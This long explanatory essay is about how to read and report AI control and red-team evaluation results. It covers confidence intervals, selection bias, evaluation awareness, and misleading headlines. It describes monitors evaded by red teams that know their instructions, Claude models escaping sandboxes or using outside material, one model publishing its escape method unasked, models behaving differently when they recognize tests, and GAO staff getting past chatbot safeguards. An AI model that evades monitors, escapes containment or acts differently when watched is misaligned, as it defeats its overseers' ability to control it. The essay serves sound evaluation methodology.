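Part of a result often holds even without the advantage the attackers were given. In the 2010 car study, the car's internal network obeyed whoever was connected to it, regardless of how they had connected. The more frightening finding, that a stranger could disable the brakes, depended on the researchers' means of access until they found other ways in.

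Suppose a red team in a control evaluation reads the monitor's instructions and then, in 10 percent of its attempts, copies a confidential file without raising an alarm. It may have succeeded because the monitor never checked that kind of file. In that case, reading the instructions only saved time, and an uninformed attacker who happened to try the same thing would also get through. Or it may have succeeded by fitting each action closely to the wording of the instructions. The real attacker could then do the same only if it could learn the wording, perhaps because the developer stores it somewhere the guarded model can read.

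Evaluators can investigate this by repeating the test without the instructions. If the success rate drops from 10 percent to 4 percent, the instructions helped this red team. But the 4 percent is only a lower bound on S(B), because a red team without the instructions may also have missed its best attack. In the worked example, S(B) would still be 18 percent.

Removing advantages one at a time can also mislead. A red team might have both a stolen password and a planted weakness that each give access to the same machine. If the evaluators remove only one, the red team can still get in with the other, so each test makes the removed advantage look unimportant. The evaluators would have to remove both to find out whether the red team could get in without them.

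Evaluators sometimes remove one of the attackers' advantages but leave another. The AI Security Institute left the planted route out of its December 2026 range, and newer models still took over the network. But the accidental foothold remained, so a careful account of the result has to mention that foothold until the institute repeats the test without it.

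## Reading the success rate

Suppose a developer runs a control evaluation on a coding model. The red team has read the monitor's instructions and tries 200 times to copy a confidential file. It succeeds 24 times, and the monitor catches it 120 times. In the other 56 attempts, the red team doesn't get the file and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm. The developer reports a success rate of 12 percent, which is 24 divided by 200.

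Another 200 attempts under the same conditions probably wouldn't produce exactly 24 successes, so a careful report gives an interval around the rate. The 95 percent interval for 24 in 200 is about 8 to 17 percent. Loosely, these are the long-run success rates that fit the result reasonably well. More exactly, if many evaluators calculated intervals this way, about 95 percent of them would contain the true rate.

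The interval is far wider with ten attempts, at about 7 to 65 percent for three successes. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts on the simulated company network in April 2026, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten in May. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, their scores would still differ by three or more about one time in four, so these scores are weak evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had failed, was better evidence.

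An observed success rate of zero also has a confidence interval. If the true rate were 3 percent, a red team would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20, so zero successes in 100 attempts gives a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent. When there are no successes, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so a developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

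These intervals account only for chance, not for a better attack that the red team missed, so S(B) can be high even when the measured success rate is zero.

### Why 200 runs may be worth 24

The interval of 8 to 17 percent also assumes that the attempts are independent, like coin flips. In AI tests they usually aren't, because evaluators run the same model many times on the same or similar tasks.

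Suppose the 200 attempts consist of ten runs on each of 20 tasks. The red team succeeds every time on two of the tasks, which accounts for 20 of the 24 successes, and once on each of four others. After the first few runs on either of the two tasks where the red team always succeeds, the remaining runs add almost no information. The evaluators have mostly learned that two of the 20 tasks have a gap in the monitoring, and a different set of 20 might have included no such tasks, or five.

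A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

effective number of attempts = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of attempts and m is the number of runs per task. The correlation ρ measures how similar the outcomes of runs on the same task are. It is 0 if knowing one run's outcome doesn't help predict the next, and 1 if it lets you predict the next with certainty. In this example ρ is about 0.8, so the 200 attempts provide roughly as much information as 24 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 4 to 30 percent.

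The wider interval is right for claims about coding work in general. If the 20 tasks were the model's entire job, running each one ten times would measure the success rate on that job quite well. Readers can't calculate either interval from the total alone, so it's worth looking for the results for each task.

Even with fresh tasks, the 200 attempts are similar in some ways, because they all used the same model, monitor and red team, and the red team may have had only one good idea for an attack. More runs would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how a different model would have done.

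### From one try to many

An attacker with a small chance of success per try can have a large chance of succeeding at least once if nobody stops it from trying again. At 2 percent per try, the chance of failing 50 times in a row is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 64 percent. Even the result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a 3 percent chance per try, which would give an attacker allowed 50 tries about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

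This calculation also assumes that the tries are independent. A 2 percent average could mean that the attack has a 2 percent chance on every task, or that it always works on one task in 50 and never on the others. In the second case, an attacker who tries 50 times on a single task still has only a 2 percent chance of success, while one who spreads the tries over 50 different tasks has about a 64 percent chance.

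Real attackers often can't keep trying, because an alarm may end their access. In the invented evaluation, each try succeeds with probability 12 percent, the monitor catches it with probability 60 percent, and it fizzles with probability 28 percent. Suppose the attacker keeps going until it either succeeds or gets caught. It can succeed on the first try, or fizzle once and then succeed, or fizzle twice and then succeed, and so on:

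0.12 + 0.28 × 0.12 + 0.28² × 0.12 + … = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60) ≈ 17 percent.

Ignoring the fizzled attempts gives the same answer, since 24 of the 144 attempts that ended in success or capture were successes, or about 17 percent. Retrying helps this attacker very little. Its chance of success is 12 percent after one try and already more than 15 percent after two. If getting caught carried no penalty, ten tries at the same 12 percent would give it a 72 percent chance.

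The catch rate therefore matters a great deal, and a headline success rate leaves it out. If a second monitor also let 12 percent of attempts through but caught only 10 percent, with the rest failing undetected, the attacker would succeed before being caught 55 percent of the time, yet both developers would report the same 12 percent success rate.

Before using this calculation, a reader should check what happens after an alarm and whether the test penalized detection. If an alarm only blocks the action and the model goes back to work, the model can keep trying, and the calculation for unpunished tries applies. If the test didn't penalize detection, a real attacker might choose stealthier attacks, which could change both the 12 percent and the 60 percent.

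### The rate as one factor among several

The 12 percent is how often an attack succeeds if the model attacks and knows the monitor's instructions. To get the chance that this happens during some period of use, a reader has to multiply three probabilities: that the model attempts an attack, that it has the advantages if it does, and that it succeeds given both.

A control evaluation measures only the last factor, because the evaluators assume the first two. The table below uses invented ranges for the first two factors and the simple interval from the 200 attempts for the last.

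| Factor | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model makes an attempt | 0.1% | 10% | Guess |
| It holds the advantages, given an attempt | 5% | 50% | Guess |
| It succeeds, given both | 8% | 17% | The evaluation |
| Product | 0.0004% | 0.85% | |

The high end is about 2,000 times the low end. Reducing this range to a single figure would hide that two of the three factors are guesses. For example, middling values of 1 percent, 20 percent and 12 percent give a risk of 0.024 percent, which looks like a measurement. Leaving the unknown factors as ranges also shows what research would help. Here, another 2,000 attempts would hardly narrow the range, because the success rate contributes only about a factor of two to the spread. Finding out whether the model can read the monitor's instructions could narrow it by up to a factor of ten.

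The product also covers only attacks made with the advantages. A full estimate has to add the chance that a model lacks them and still succeeds, so the total risk may be higher than even the high end in the table.

Developers sometimes express such factors in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misaligned models on a chain of claims, including that severe, pervasive misalignment the company has failed to notice is "very unlikely" and, later, that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from it. These two claims correspond loosely to the chance of an attempt and the chance that safeguards hold. Such wording avoids false precision, but two readers may attach quite different numbers to "somewhat likely".

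Occasionally a source lets readers separate two of the factors. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. Nobody had asked it to try, so the first figure is a propensity. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about one in five attempts succeeded, but both figures are heavily rounded, so the true ratio could be from about one in 11 to one in three.

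A rate also depends on what its denominator includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The company first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It found a fourth in a set that this scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. This roughly 2,500-fold difference comes from the choice of transcripts, not from a change in the models' safety. The wider search was useful for finding incidents that the first scan had missed, but its total is a poor denominator because it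 includes environments with no way out, from which a model can't break into an outside system. The UK test of July 2026 raises a similar problem, since Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 and other denominators are possible.

### Picking the best attack

Red teams usually try many attacks and report the best one. If they calculate its success rate from the same attempts they used to choose it, the rate will tend to be too high.

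Suppose a red team tries 20 different attacks, 50 times each, and every one of them has a true success rate of 10 percent. Some will do better than others by luck. If the results are independent, the best attack will succeed nearly 19 percent of the time on average. The red team will think it has found an unusually good attack, but on new tasks it would succeed about 10 percent of the time, like the other 19.

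Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the attack on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. If the red team in the invented evaluation settled on its attack during practice and then ran the 200 attempts on tasks it hadn't seen, the 12 percent is free of this bias. Rerunning the attack on the practice tasks would be a weaker check, because the attack may exploit a quirk that other tasks don't share. Splitting the tasks leaves fewer for each purpose, and the second set no longer counts as unseen once someone has used it to choose between attacks.

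An evaluation that favors the attackers can overstate their success rate, but a red team's failure to find the best attack pushes the estimate down. Some evaluators may accept the overstatement because it errs toward caution. Nobody knows whether the two errors are similar in size, though, so it isn't safe to rely on one to cancel the other.

Defenders can introduce the opposite bias. A developer who adjusts a monitor until it stops the red team's attacks on a set of tasks, and then reports the success rate on those same tasks, will make the monitor look better than it is. Testing on new tasks helps here too, but the red team should also be allowed to adapt to the adjusted monitor.

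### Comparing models under the same conditions

Many of these problems matter less if the question is which of two models does worse on the same test, because any unusually tempting scenarios are tempting for both.

Anthropic's propensity tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model it released in November 2026, are an example. The testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit which files and networks a model can reach, and recorded whether they used material from outside it. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal 2026) gives the results for more than 1,800 scenarios. Mythos 5.2 used outside material in 3.1 percent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the older Mythos 5 in 39 percent. The original source for the Mythos 5.2 result is its system card, the document in which Anthropic publishes its tests of a model. *Fable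 and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on the card, lists the sandbox escapes under section 6.5.1.

The difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent is too small to be informative. Even with 1,800 independent scenarios per model, luck alone could easily produce a gap of a full percentage point. The gap between 3.1 and 39 percent is too large to attribute to luck, even if the scenarios were so similar that 1,800 of them carried only as much information as 100 independent ones. The intervals would then be about 1 to 9 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 30 to 49 percent for Mythos 5, which are still far apart.

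The absolute rates are much less stable, as a related Anthropic test called Siren shows. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. According to Faisal, the test has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios across 26 sandboxes, so every model faces the same ones. The newest models, including Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. In just 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, they went on to use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The escape rate for Mythos 5.2 could therefore be reported as around 1 percent, 3 percent, or above 20 percent, depending on the test and on what counts as an escape.

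The wording of the instructions also affected the rate substantially. Removing text that gave a model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules made every model at least 68 percent less likely to reach outside. Real users' instructions vary at least this much, so no single figure from Siren can be the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic cautions against reading the results that way.

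The ranking of the models stayed the same when the test changed. In Siren, Mythos 5 misused outside material in 25.8 percent of scenarios, at least 16 times as often as any of the newest models. A ratio measured in tempting scenarios may not hold in ordinary ones, because one model may respond more strongly to temptation than another. But only a very strange difference between the models would reverse a gap that large.

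If the conditions stay fixed and a developer trains its models until they pass the test, later models will do better on that test than on situations it doesn't cover. This is the selection problem again, spread over several generations of models, and the remedy is still new scenarios. Siren could be affected, since Anthropic now runs it on new models before release, partly to decide which problems to address, according to O'Rahilly and Kaviani.

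### When the models suspect a test

Comparing models under fixed conditions also assumes that they respond to the scenario in the same way. That assumption fails if one model recognizes the scenario as a test more often than the other. If the newer model does, its low rate might partly reflect that it behaves well when it knows it is being tested.

There is some evidence that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from the Mythos 5.2 system card for a separate set of behavioral audits. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. A score of 6 means that the readings connected this awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts,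 compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behavior.

If Mythos 5.2 recognized 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios as tests and never used outside material in those, its overall rate of 3.1 percent would imply a rate of about 5.4 percent in the rest. That is still far below Mythos 5's 39 percent. Recognition could explain the entire gap only if it suppressed the behavior in about 92 percent of scenarios.

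The 43 percent comes from different tests and counts only the cases in which the judge could tie awareness to a choice, so the share in the sandbox test could be higher. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which predates Mythos 5.2, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The calculation also assumes that the recognized scenarios were otherwise like the rest. If the most tempting ones were also the easiest to recognize, the true rate would be higher than 5.4 percent. The figures that cheema quotes don't include Mythos 5, so they can't show how much awareness has grown since the model that scored 39 percent.

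Recognizing the test might even raise a model's success rate, if the model takes the weakened sandbox for a puzzle or assumes that nothing outside it is real. The newer model would then behave better in real use than in the test.

Anthropic hasn't fully established why its newer models did better on Siren, as 杨 reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026). Its researchers think training on respecting boundaries probably contributed. For the UK test of July 2026, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and the AI Security Institute as disagreeing over whether training or awareness of being tested explains the newer models' better behavior.

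Evaluators could investigate by running versions of the same scenarios that look more or less like a test, and checking that the models' suspicion varies between them. If Mythos 5.2's rate stayed near 3 percent in the versions it found most convincing, awareness would be a poor explanation for its improvement. If its rate rose as its suspicion fell, the rate from the versions that made it least suspicious would be the one to compare with Mythos 5's.

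## How such results get misreported

Most people learn about a test from a headline or short summary, which has room for the finding but often not for the conditions behind it. Some of the resulting errors make a test sound more alarming than it was, and others more reassuring. The table shows five of these errors, using the invented evaluation in which a red team that had read the monitor's instructions copied a confidential file in 24 of 200 attempts. The fourth row instead supposes that the red team failed in all 100 attempts.

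| Error | Careless sentence | Careful sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the condition | "The company's AI beat its security monitor." | "A red team that had read the monitor's instructions got a confidential file past it in 24 of 200 attempts." |
| Turning capability into propensity | "The company's AI tries to steal confidential files." | "The model could sometimes steal a file when testers told it to. They didn't test whether it would do so unasked." |
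| Turning a conditional rate into a forecast | "There is a 12 percent chance that the AI will steal the company's files." | "If the model attacks and knows the monitor's instructions, about 12 percent of its attempts succeed." |
| Reading "the defense held" as "the system is safe" | "The AI can't get past the monitor." | "This red team failed in 100 attempts. It may have missed a better attack." |
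| Dismissing the finding as contrived | "The result means nothing, because a real model wouldn't have the instructions." | "The red team had the instructions. The developer hasn't shown that the attack needs them, or that the model can't get them." |

An accurate number can mislead when it is reported without the conditions of the test. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks on Firefox's JavaScript software in 72 percent of trials, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. This was a capability test that gave the model large advantages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company supplied known crashes as starting points and left out other layers of the browser's defenses. Nearly every success relied on the same two bugs, both since fixed.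 Understanding AI included these conditions and explained that the attacks wouldn't let a website take over a user's machine. It would therefore be false to say that Mythos can hack Firefox 72 percent of the time. The improvement over Opus 4.6 is still striking, because both models faced the same task.

Sometimes a single word makes a report misleading. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and obscures important issues. TechSpot's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (2026) used the word for the UK incident of July 2026. Anthropic notes that the testers in that incident had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the model's cyber safeguards.

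The word "escape" can also mislead. When Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* reported that Claude had "managed to escape a sandbox environment". But according to Anthropic, the testers had connected the models to the internet by mistake while telling them they were in a simulation without internet access, so the models didn't have to escape anything to reach real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported both the accidental connection and the missing safeguards. It rightly attributed to Anthropic the claim that the company's usual safeguards would have blocked the behavior, since those safeguards weren't running in the tests.

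The system card also reports that when outside testers put an early snapshot of Mythos Preview in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, it found no new way out. Anthropic treats the outside testers' results as only a lower bound, and as with Cooling Tower, a newer version might succeed where this one failed. A careless writer could easily turn the result into false reassurance that a well-maintained sandbox can hold the model.

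### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

Anthropic disclosed its best-known sandbox test in April 2026, in the same system card, under the label "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape", which covers two separate acts. A simulated user told an earlier version of Mythos Preview to try to escape a secured test computer and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model did both. Then, in what Anthropic called "a concerning and unasked-for effort to demonstrate its success", it posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

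Some accounts left out that the model had been told to try to escape. An unsigned item on the Chinese portal NetEase described the escape and the email, and added, "No one told it to do this." It also criticized Anthropic for not explaining how the model came up with an escape plan without instructions, although Anthropic had said the model was given instructions. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) summed up the episode as "Hack + brag" and didn't mention the request.

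The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) also omitted the request, and described the test as showing what the model did in an "uncontrolled" environment. Its headline continued "so the company won't release it", presenting the escape as the reason for withholding the model. In the system card, Anthropic attributes that decision largely to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

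Anthropic's wording may have contributed to the confusion. It wrote in a footnote that the researcher learned of the escape from "an unexpected email from the model while eating a sandwich in a park". Many writers repeated this detail, and a reader who sees only that sentence could easily take "unexpected" to mean that nobody had asked for the email.

Other writers understated the importance of the second act. The blogger theaicommons, in *The Anthropic scam?*, reports the request correctly and concludes that the software "did exactly what it was asked to do — and a little more". But the "little more" is the only evidence of what the model does unasked. A locksmith hired to test a door is doing the job by getting in, but not by publishing instructions for opening it.

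An article can be accurate even when its headline is alarming. Landymore, in *Anthropic Warns That “Reckless” Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, reports both the instruction to escape and the unrequested posting. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) separates the two most clearly. Its editor limited the entry to the posting and explicitly excluded the escape and the email, because the simulated user had asked for those. By contrast, Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives the escape and the posting together as an example of "reckless, deceptive, and unauthorized actions", though that description fits the posting much better than the escape.

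The escape shows that this version could defeat the restrictions on that computer when told to, a capability Anthropic called potentially dangerous. But the model's weights (the numbers that make it work, which it would need in order to run elsewhere) were on a separate system, and Anthropic wrote that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment".

The posting is weak evidence of propensity. It happened only once, so it doesn't show how often the model would do this, and it followed an instruction to break out, which may have made showing off the result seem like part of the task. Anthropic says it changed the training afterwards and has not seen the final version misbehave as severely, but that such tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent".

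A careful writer could have given the essentials in two sentences: "An early version of Mythos Preview was told to break out of a test computer and contact a researcher, and it succeeded. It then published details of how it had done so, without being asked."

### The GAO test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, had its own staff act as attackers to test safeguards against misuse. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two produced plans for a bombing and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, each in less than 12 hours.

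GAO's prompts triggered safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions. GAO then got around the safeguards with techniques it describes as common. It checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information in the plans wasn't new, but GAO says the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

GAO summarizes the same tests twice on its web page, and the shorter summary makes the stronger claim. In the "Fast Facts" at the top, GAO writes that its prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". Further down, it writes that they produced "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". Only the second summary mentions the safeguards. In the title of an interview with its official Kevin Walsh, GAO also asks whether the platforms "Would Create Viable Attack Plans". That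 wording is about propensity, or what the platforms tend to do, and readers could easily answer with a plain yes. The longer summary supports the narrower answer that the platforms did so after GAO had worked around their safeguards.

News outlets differed in how much of this they put in their headlines. Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, left the safeguards out of the headline but mentioned in the summary line that investigators had bypassed them. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, did much the same. ABC News (2026), in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, used only a few more words to tell readers that this was a test, that somebody was using the models, and that safeguards were in place.

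Each of four widely used products had safeguards that a determined user could beat within half a day, using methods that GAO considered common. The usual objection that no real attacker has such advantages is therefore weak here.

One plan per platform isn't enough to establish a success rate. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) points out that the summary doesn't show how often ordinary users could get the same results. One plan each is also too little to rank the platforms. GAO labeled them A to D in its results and assigned them to the two scenarios at random, so a difference between two plans might reflect the scenario rather than the safeguards.

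The claim about hours rather than months needs separate evidence. To measure how much time AI saves, GAO would have had to compare its results with those of similar people planning the same attacks without AI, and its summary describes no such comparison. The claim could still be true, since chatbots can quickly gather and organize scattered information.

The result can also be misreported as reassuring in two ways. The safeguards responded every time but didn't prevent the plans, so it is wrong to say they worked. An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it before the attacker succeeds. It is also wrong to dismiss the result on the grounds that the information was already available, because GAO was concerned about how quickly the platforms put it together.

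A fair short version would be: "Government investigators got around the safeguards of four popular chatbots and obtained one attack plan from each in under 12 hours. The plans contained no new information."

### The airport tests of 2015

Disputes about what testers knew are much older than AI chatbots. A famous one followed the US military war game Millennium Challenge 2002. Another began in June 2015, when ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or about 95 percent. The figure came from officials briefed on work by the Department of Homeland Security's internal watchdog, the inspector general. The department soon reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening.

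The ABC story recalled a 2013 hearing at which John Pistole, then head of the TSA, described the government's red teams as "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures exactly. If that was true of the 2015 testers, they had a large advantage, and their success would be weaker evidence that an ordinary attacker could get through.

John Roth, the inspector general, gave a different account to a House committee in November 2015. He said the testers were auditors from his own office with no special knowledge or training. They had run tests at eight airports of different sizes, with consistent results, and had found failures of equipment, procedures and staff. The detailed results remained classified, so his public testimony supports the claim that the failures were serious but doesn't confirm the leaked 95 percent figure.

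Roth's account removes the main reason for dismissing the tests as contrived. The auditors still had one advantage, because they wouldn't go to prison if caught with a fake bomb. The risk of prison might make a real attacker visibly nervous, or deter them from trying. But that difference doesn't explain why a scanner or screener failed to find the item.

The opposite error was to read the figure as a forecast, as if screeners missed 95 percent of the weapons that passengers carry. The auditors were trying to get items through, whereas many passengers caught with guns say they forgot they had them, and a gun left in a bag may be easier to find than a hidden one. Screeners found more than 2,200 guns in carry-on bags in 2014, but nobody knows how many they missed, so that number doesn't show that they did well either.

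A careful report at the time could have read: "Auditors posing as passengers reportedly got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts." After Roth testified, it could also have included his statement that the auditors had no special training.

### Exaggeration that starts at the source

The phrases "unexpected email" and "verified, feasible attacks" came from the organizations that ran the tests, not from reporters. Research on health news suggests that this is common, and that the wording of an announcement has a lot to do with what the public reads.

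*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. The table shows how often press releases exaggerated, and how often news stories did, depending on whether the press release had.

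| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News, if the release exaggerated | News, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The pattern is strong, but the study was observational. Press officers and reporters may both tend to exaggerate certain findings, in which case a more careful press release would make less difference than the table suggests.

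Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomized trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They assigned each release to one of four conditions: a headline and main claims adjusted to fit the strength of the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, both, or neither. Press offices didn't always use the assigned wording.

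The effects were small when the researchers compared the groups as assigned. News headlines fitted the evidence 56 percent of the time when the researchers had assigned an adjusted release, against 52 percent otherwise, and caveats appeared in 15 percent of the news, against 10 percent. When the researchers grouped the releases by what they actually contained, the differences were much larger, at 60 against 32 percent for headlines and 20 percent against none for caveats. This second comparison isn't randomized, and offices that accept careful wording may differ from those that don't. The true effect of careful wording is therefore uncertain, though news coverage was better with it in both comparisons.

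The trial found no sign that more careful headlines and claims reduced news coverage, which removes one excuse for exaggerating. But even when a press release contained a caveat, about four fifths of the news stories left it out. This is a reason to put the condition on a red-team result inside the main claim, as in "a red team that had read the monitor's instructions", where a reporter is less likely to drop it by accident than in a separate sentence about limitations. Health reporters may behave differently from those who cover AI, so the exact figures may not apply to AI news.

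### An outside review of the Mythos claims

Readers can assess the claims in an announcement separately instead of believing or dismissing all of it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, first divided Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview into two claims, that it was much better at finding weaknesses in software and that it was much better at exploiting known weaknesses.

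The evidence for the second claim was strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cybersecurity tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

The review also explained why some skeptics had thought the two models were equal. They had read the scores correctly, but some were using scores from an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on tests so easy for both models that the scores couldn't show a difference.

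The first claim was harder to judge. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious weaknesses recorded in May 2026 was 262 percent above the 2025 baseline, but spending had also risen. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to search for weaknesses, and with that much extra effort, earlier models might have found many of them too.

The software project curl was a more demanding case because its code is heavily audited and its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found only one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. One project isn't enough to settle the question, particularly one with so few weaknesses left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the advantage in finding weaknesses probably lay more in raising fewer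 false alarms and judging which weaknesses mattered most.

Epoch AI still rejected the idea that the model's abilities were only hype. It forecast that they would force much faster software repairs if they became widely available. The seven-month figure also depends on conditions. Many of the tests behind it gave the model a description of a known weakness, and one of the largest switched off standard protections. The figure therefore measures progress at a particular skill, and a writer who reported it as "cyberattacks are seven months ahead of schedule" would be making the first error in the table.

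## Reporting rules from wargames and exercises

Armies have used wargames for training and planning since the 1820s, and their handbooks contain reporting rules that would also help with AI tests. In a wargame, people play the opposing sides of a mock conflict and face the consequences of their decisions. In an exercise, actual forces or staff rehearse procedures. Both usually have umpires, often called the control cell, who rule on what happens when the two sides meet.

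AI control evaluations usually favor the red team. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military wargame, the organizers instead ended up favoring the blue team, and officials then cited the results to support their own ideas.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Zenko (2015) gives the fullest account in *Millennium Challenge*, based on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Congress ordered the exercise, which cost $250 million and ran for three weeks in July and August 2002. About 13,500 people took part, some with real troops and aircraft at nine sites and others in computer simulations at 17 more. A blue team of 350 played the US military of 2007, and a red team of 90 played a hostile force in the Persian Gulf.

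The organizer, US Joint Forces Command, wanted to assess a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". One supporting idea was "effects-based operations", which combine military force with diplomatic, economic and other kinds of pressure. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, called the game "free play" beforehand and said that the red team could win.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team. When the blue team issued an ultimatum that effectively demanded surrender, he expected an attack and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. According to Zenko, they sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. The control cell then refloated the fleet, and the game continued under growing restrictions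 on the red team.

Three days before the event ended, Van Riper wrote a memorandum to his superiors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon declassified in part in April 2024. In it he went through the restrictions one at a time, usually giving the organizers' reason for each and his judgment of how much it would impair the assessment. The table shows four of the restrictions.

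| Restriction on the red team | Organizers' reason | Effect on the assessment, according to Van Riper |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night, except in response to blue | Too few staff to run the blue side around the clock | Significant |
| No attacks on blue forces traveling to the region before the start | The blue team couldn't revise its orders in that period | Moderate |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for the red commander; later, that the blue response would involve more highly classified material | Significant |
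| Exercise director gives orders to red forces, bypassing Van Riper | The simulation had to match the live events | Very significant |

The blue team also had weapons that the Pentagon didn't expect to own by 2007. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

Later in the game, the controllers decided some outcomes in advance. They told the red team to switch on its air-defense radars so that blue forces could destroy the radars. When the blue team couldn't gather enough force to capture four islands, the controllers had the defenders of two islands surrender. When the blue team couldn't find the red commander in the simulation, the controllers scripted his location every day until his planned death on August 9. By then Van Riper had stepped down from command and become an adviser. He concluded that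 the event could be presented only as training that had perhaps helped develop some procedures.

Officials presented it as much more than that. According to Zenko, they told press conferences that every major concept had been validated, and the trade association AFCEA repeated in its magazine that the experiment had "tested and validated" new concepts. Slate later recalled that a retired colonel liked the ideas but objected to the suggestion that "we've validated them, and now it's time to pay for them".

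Kernan himself was more careful. At a Pentagon briefing that September, transcribed as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward. He still believed in effects-based operations but said the concept "ain't ready yet".

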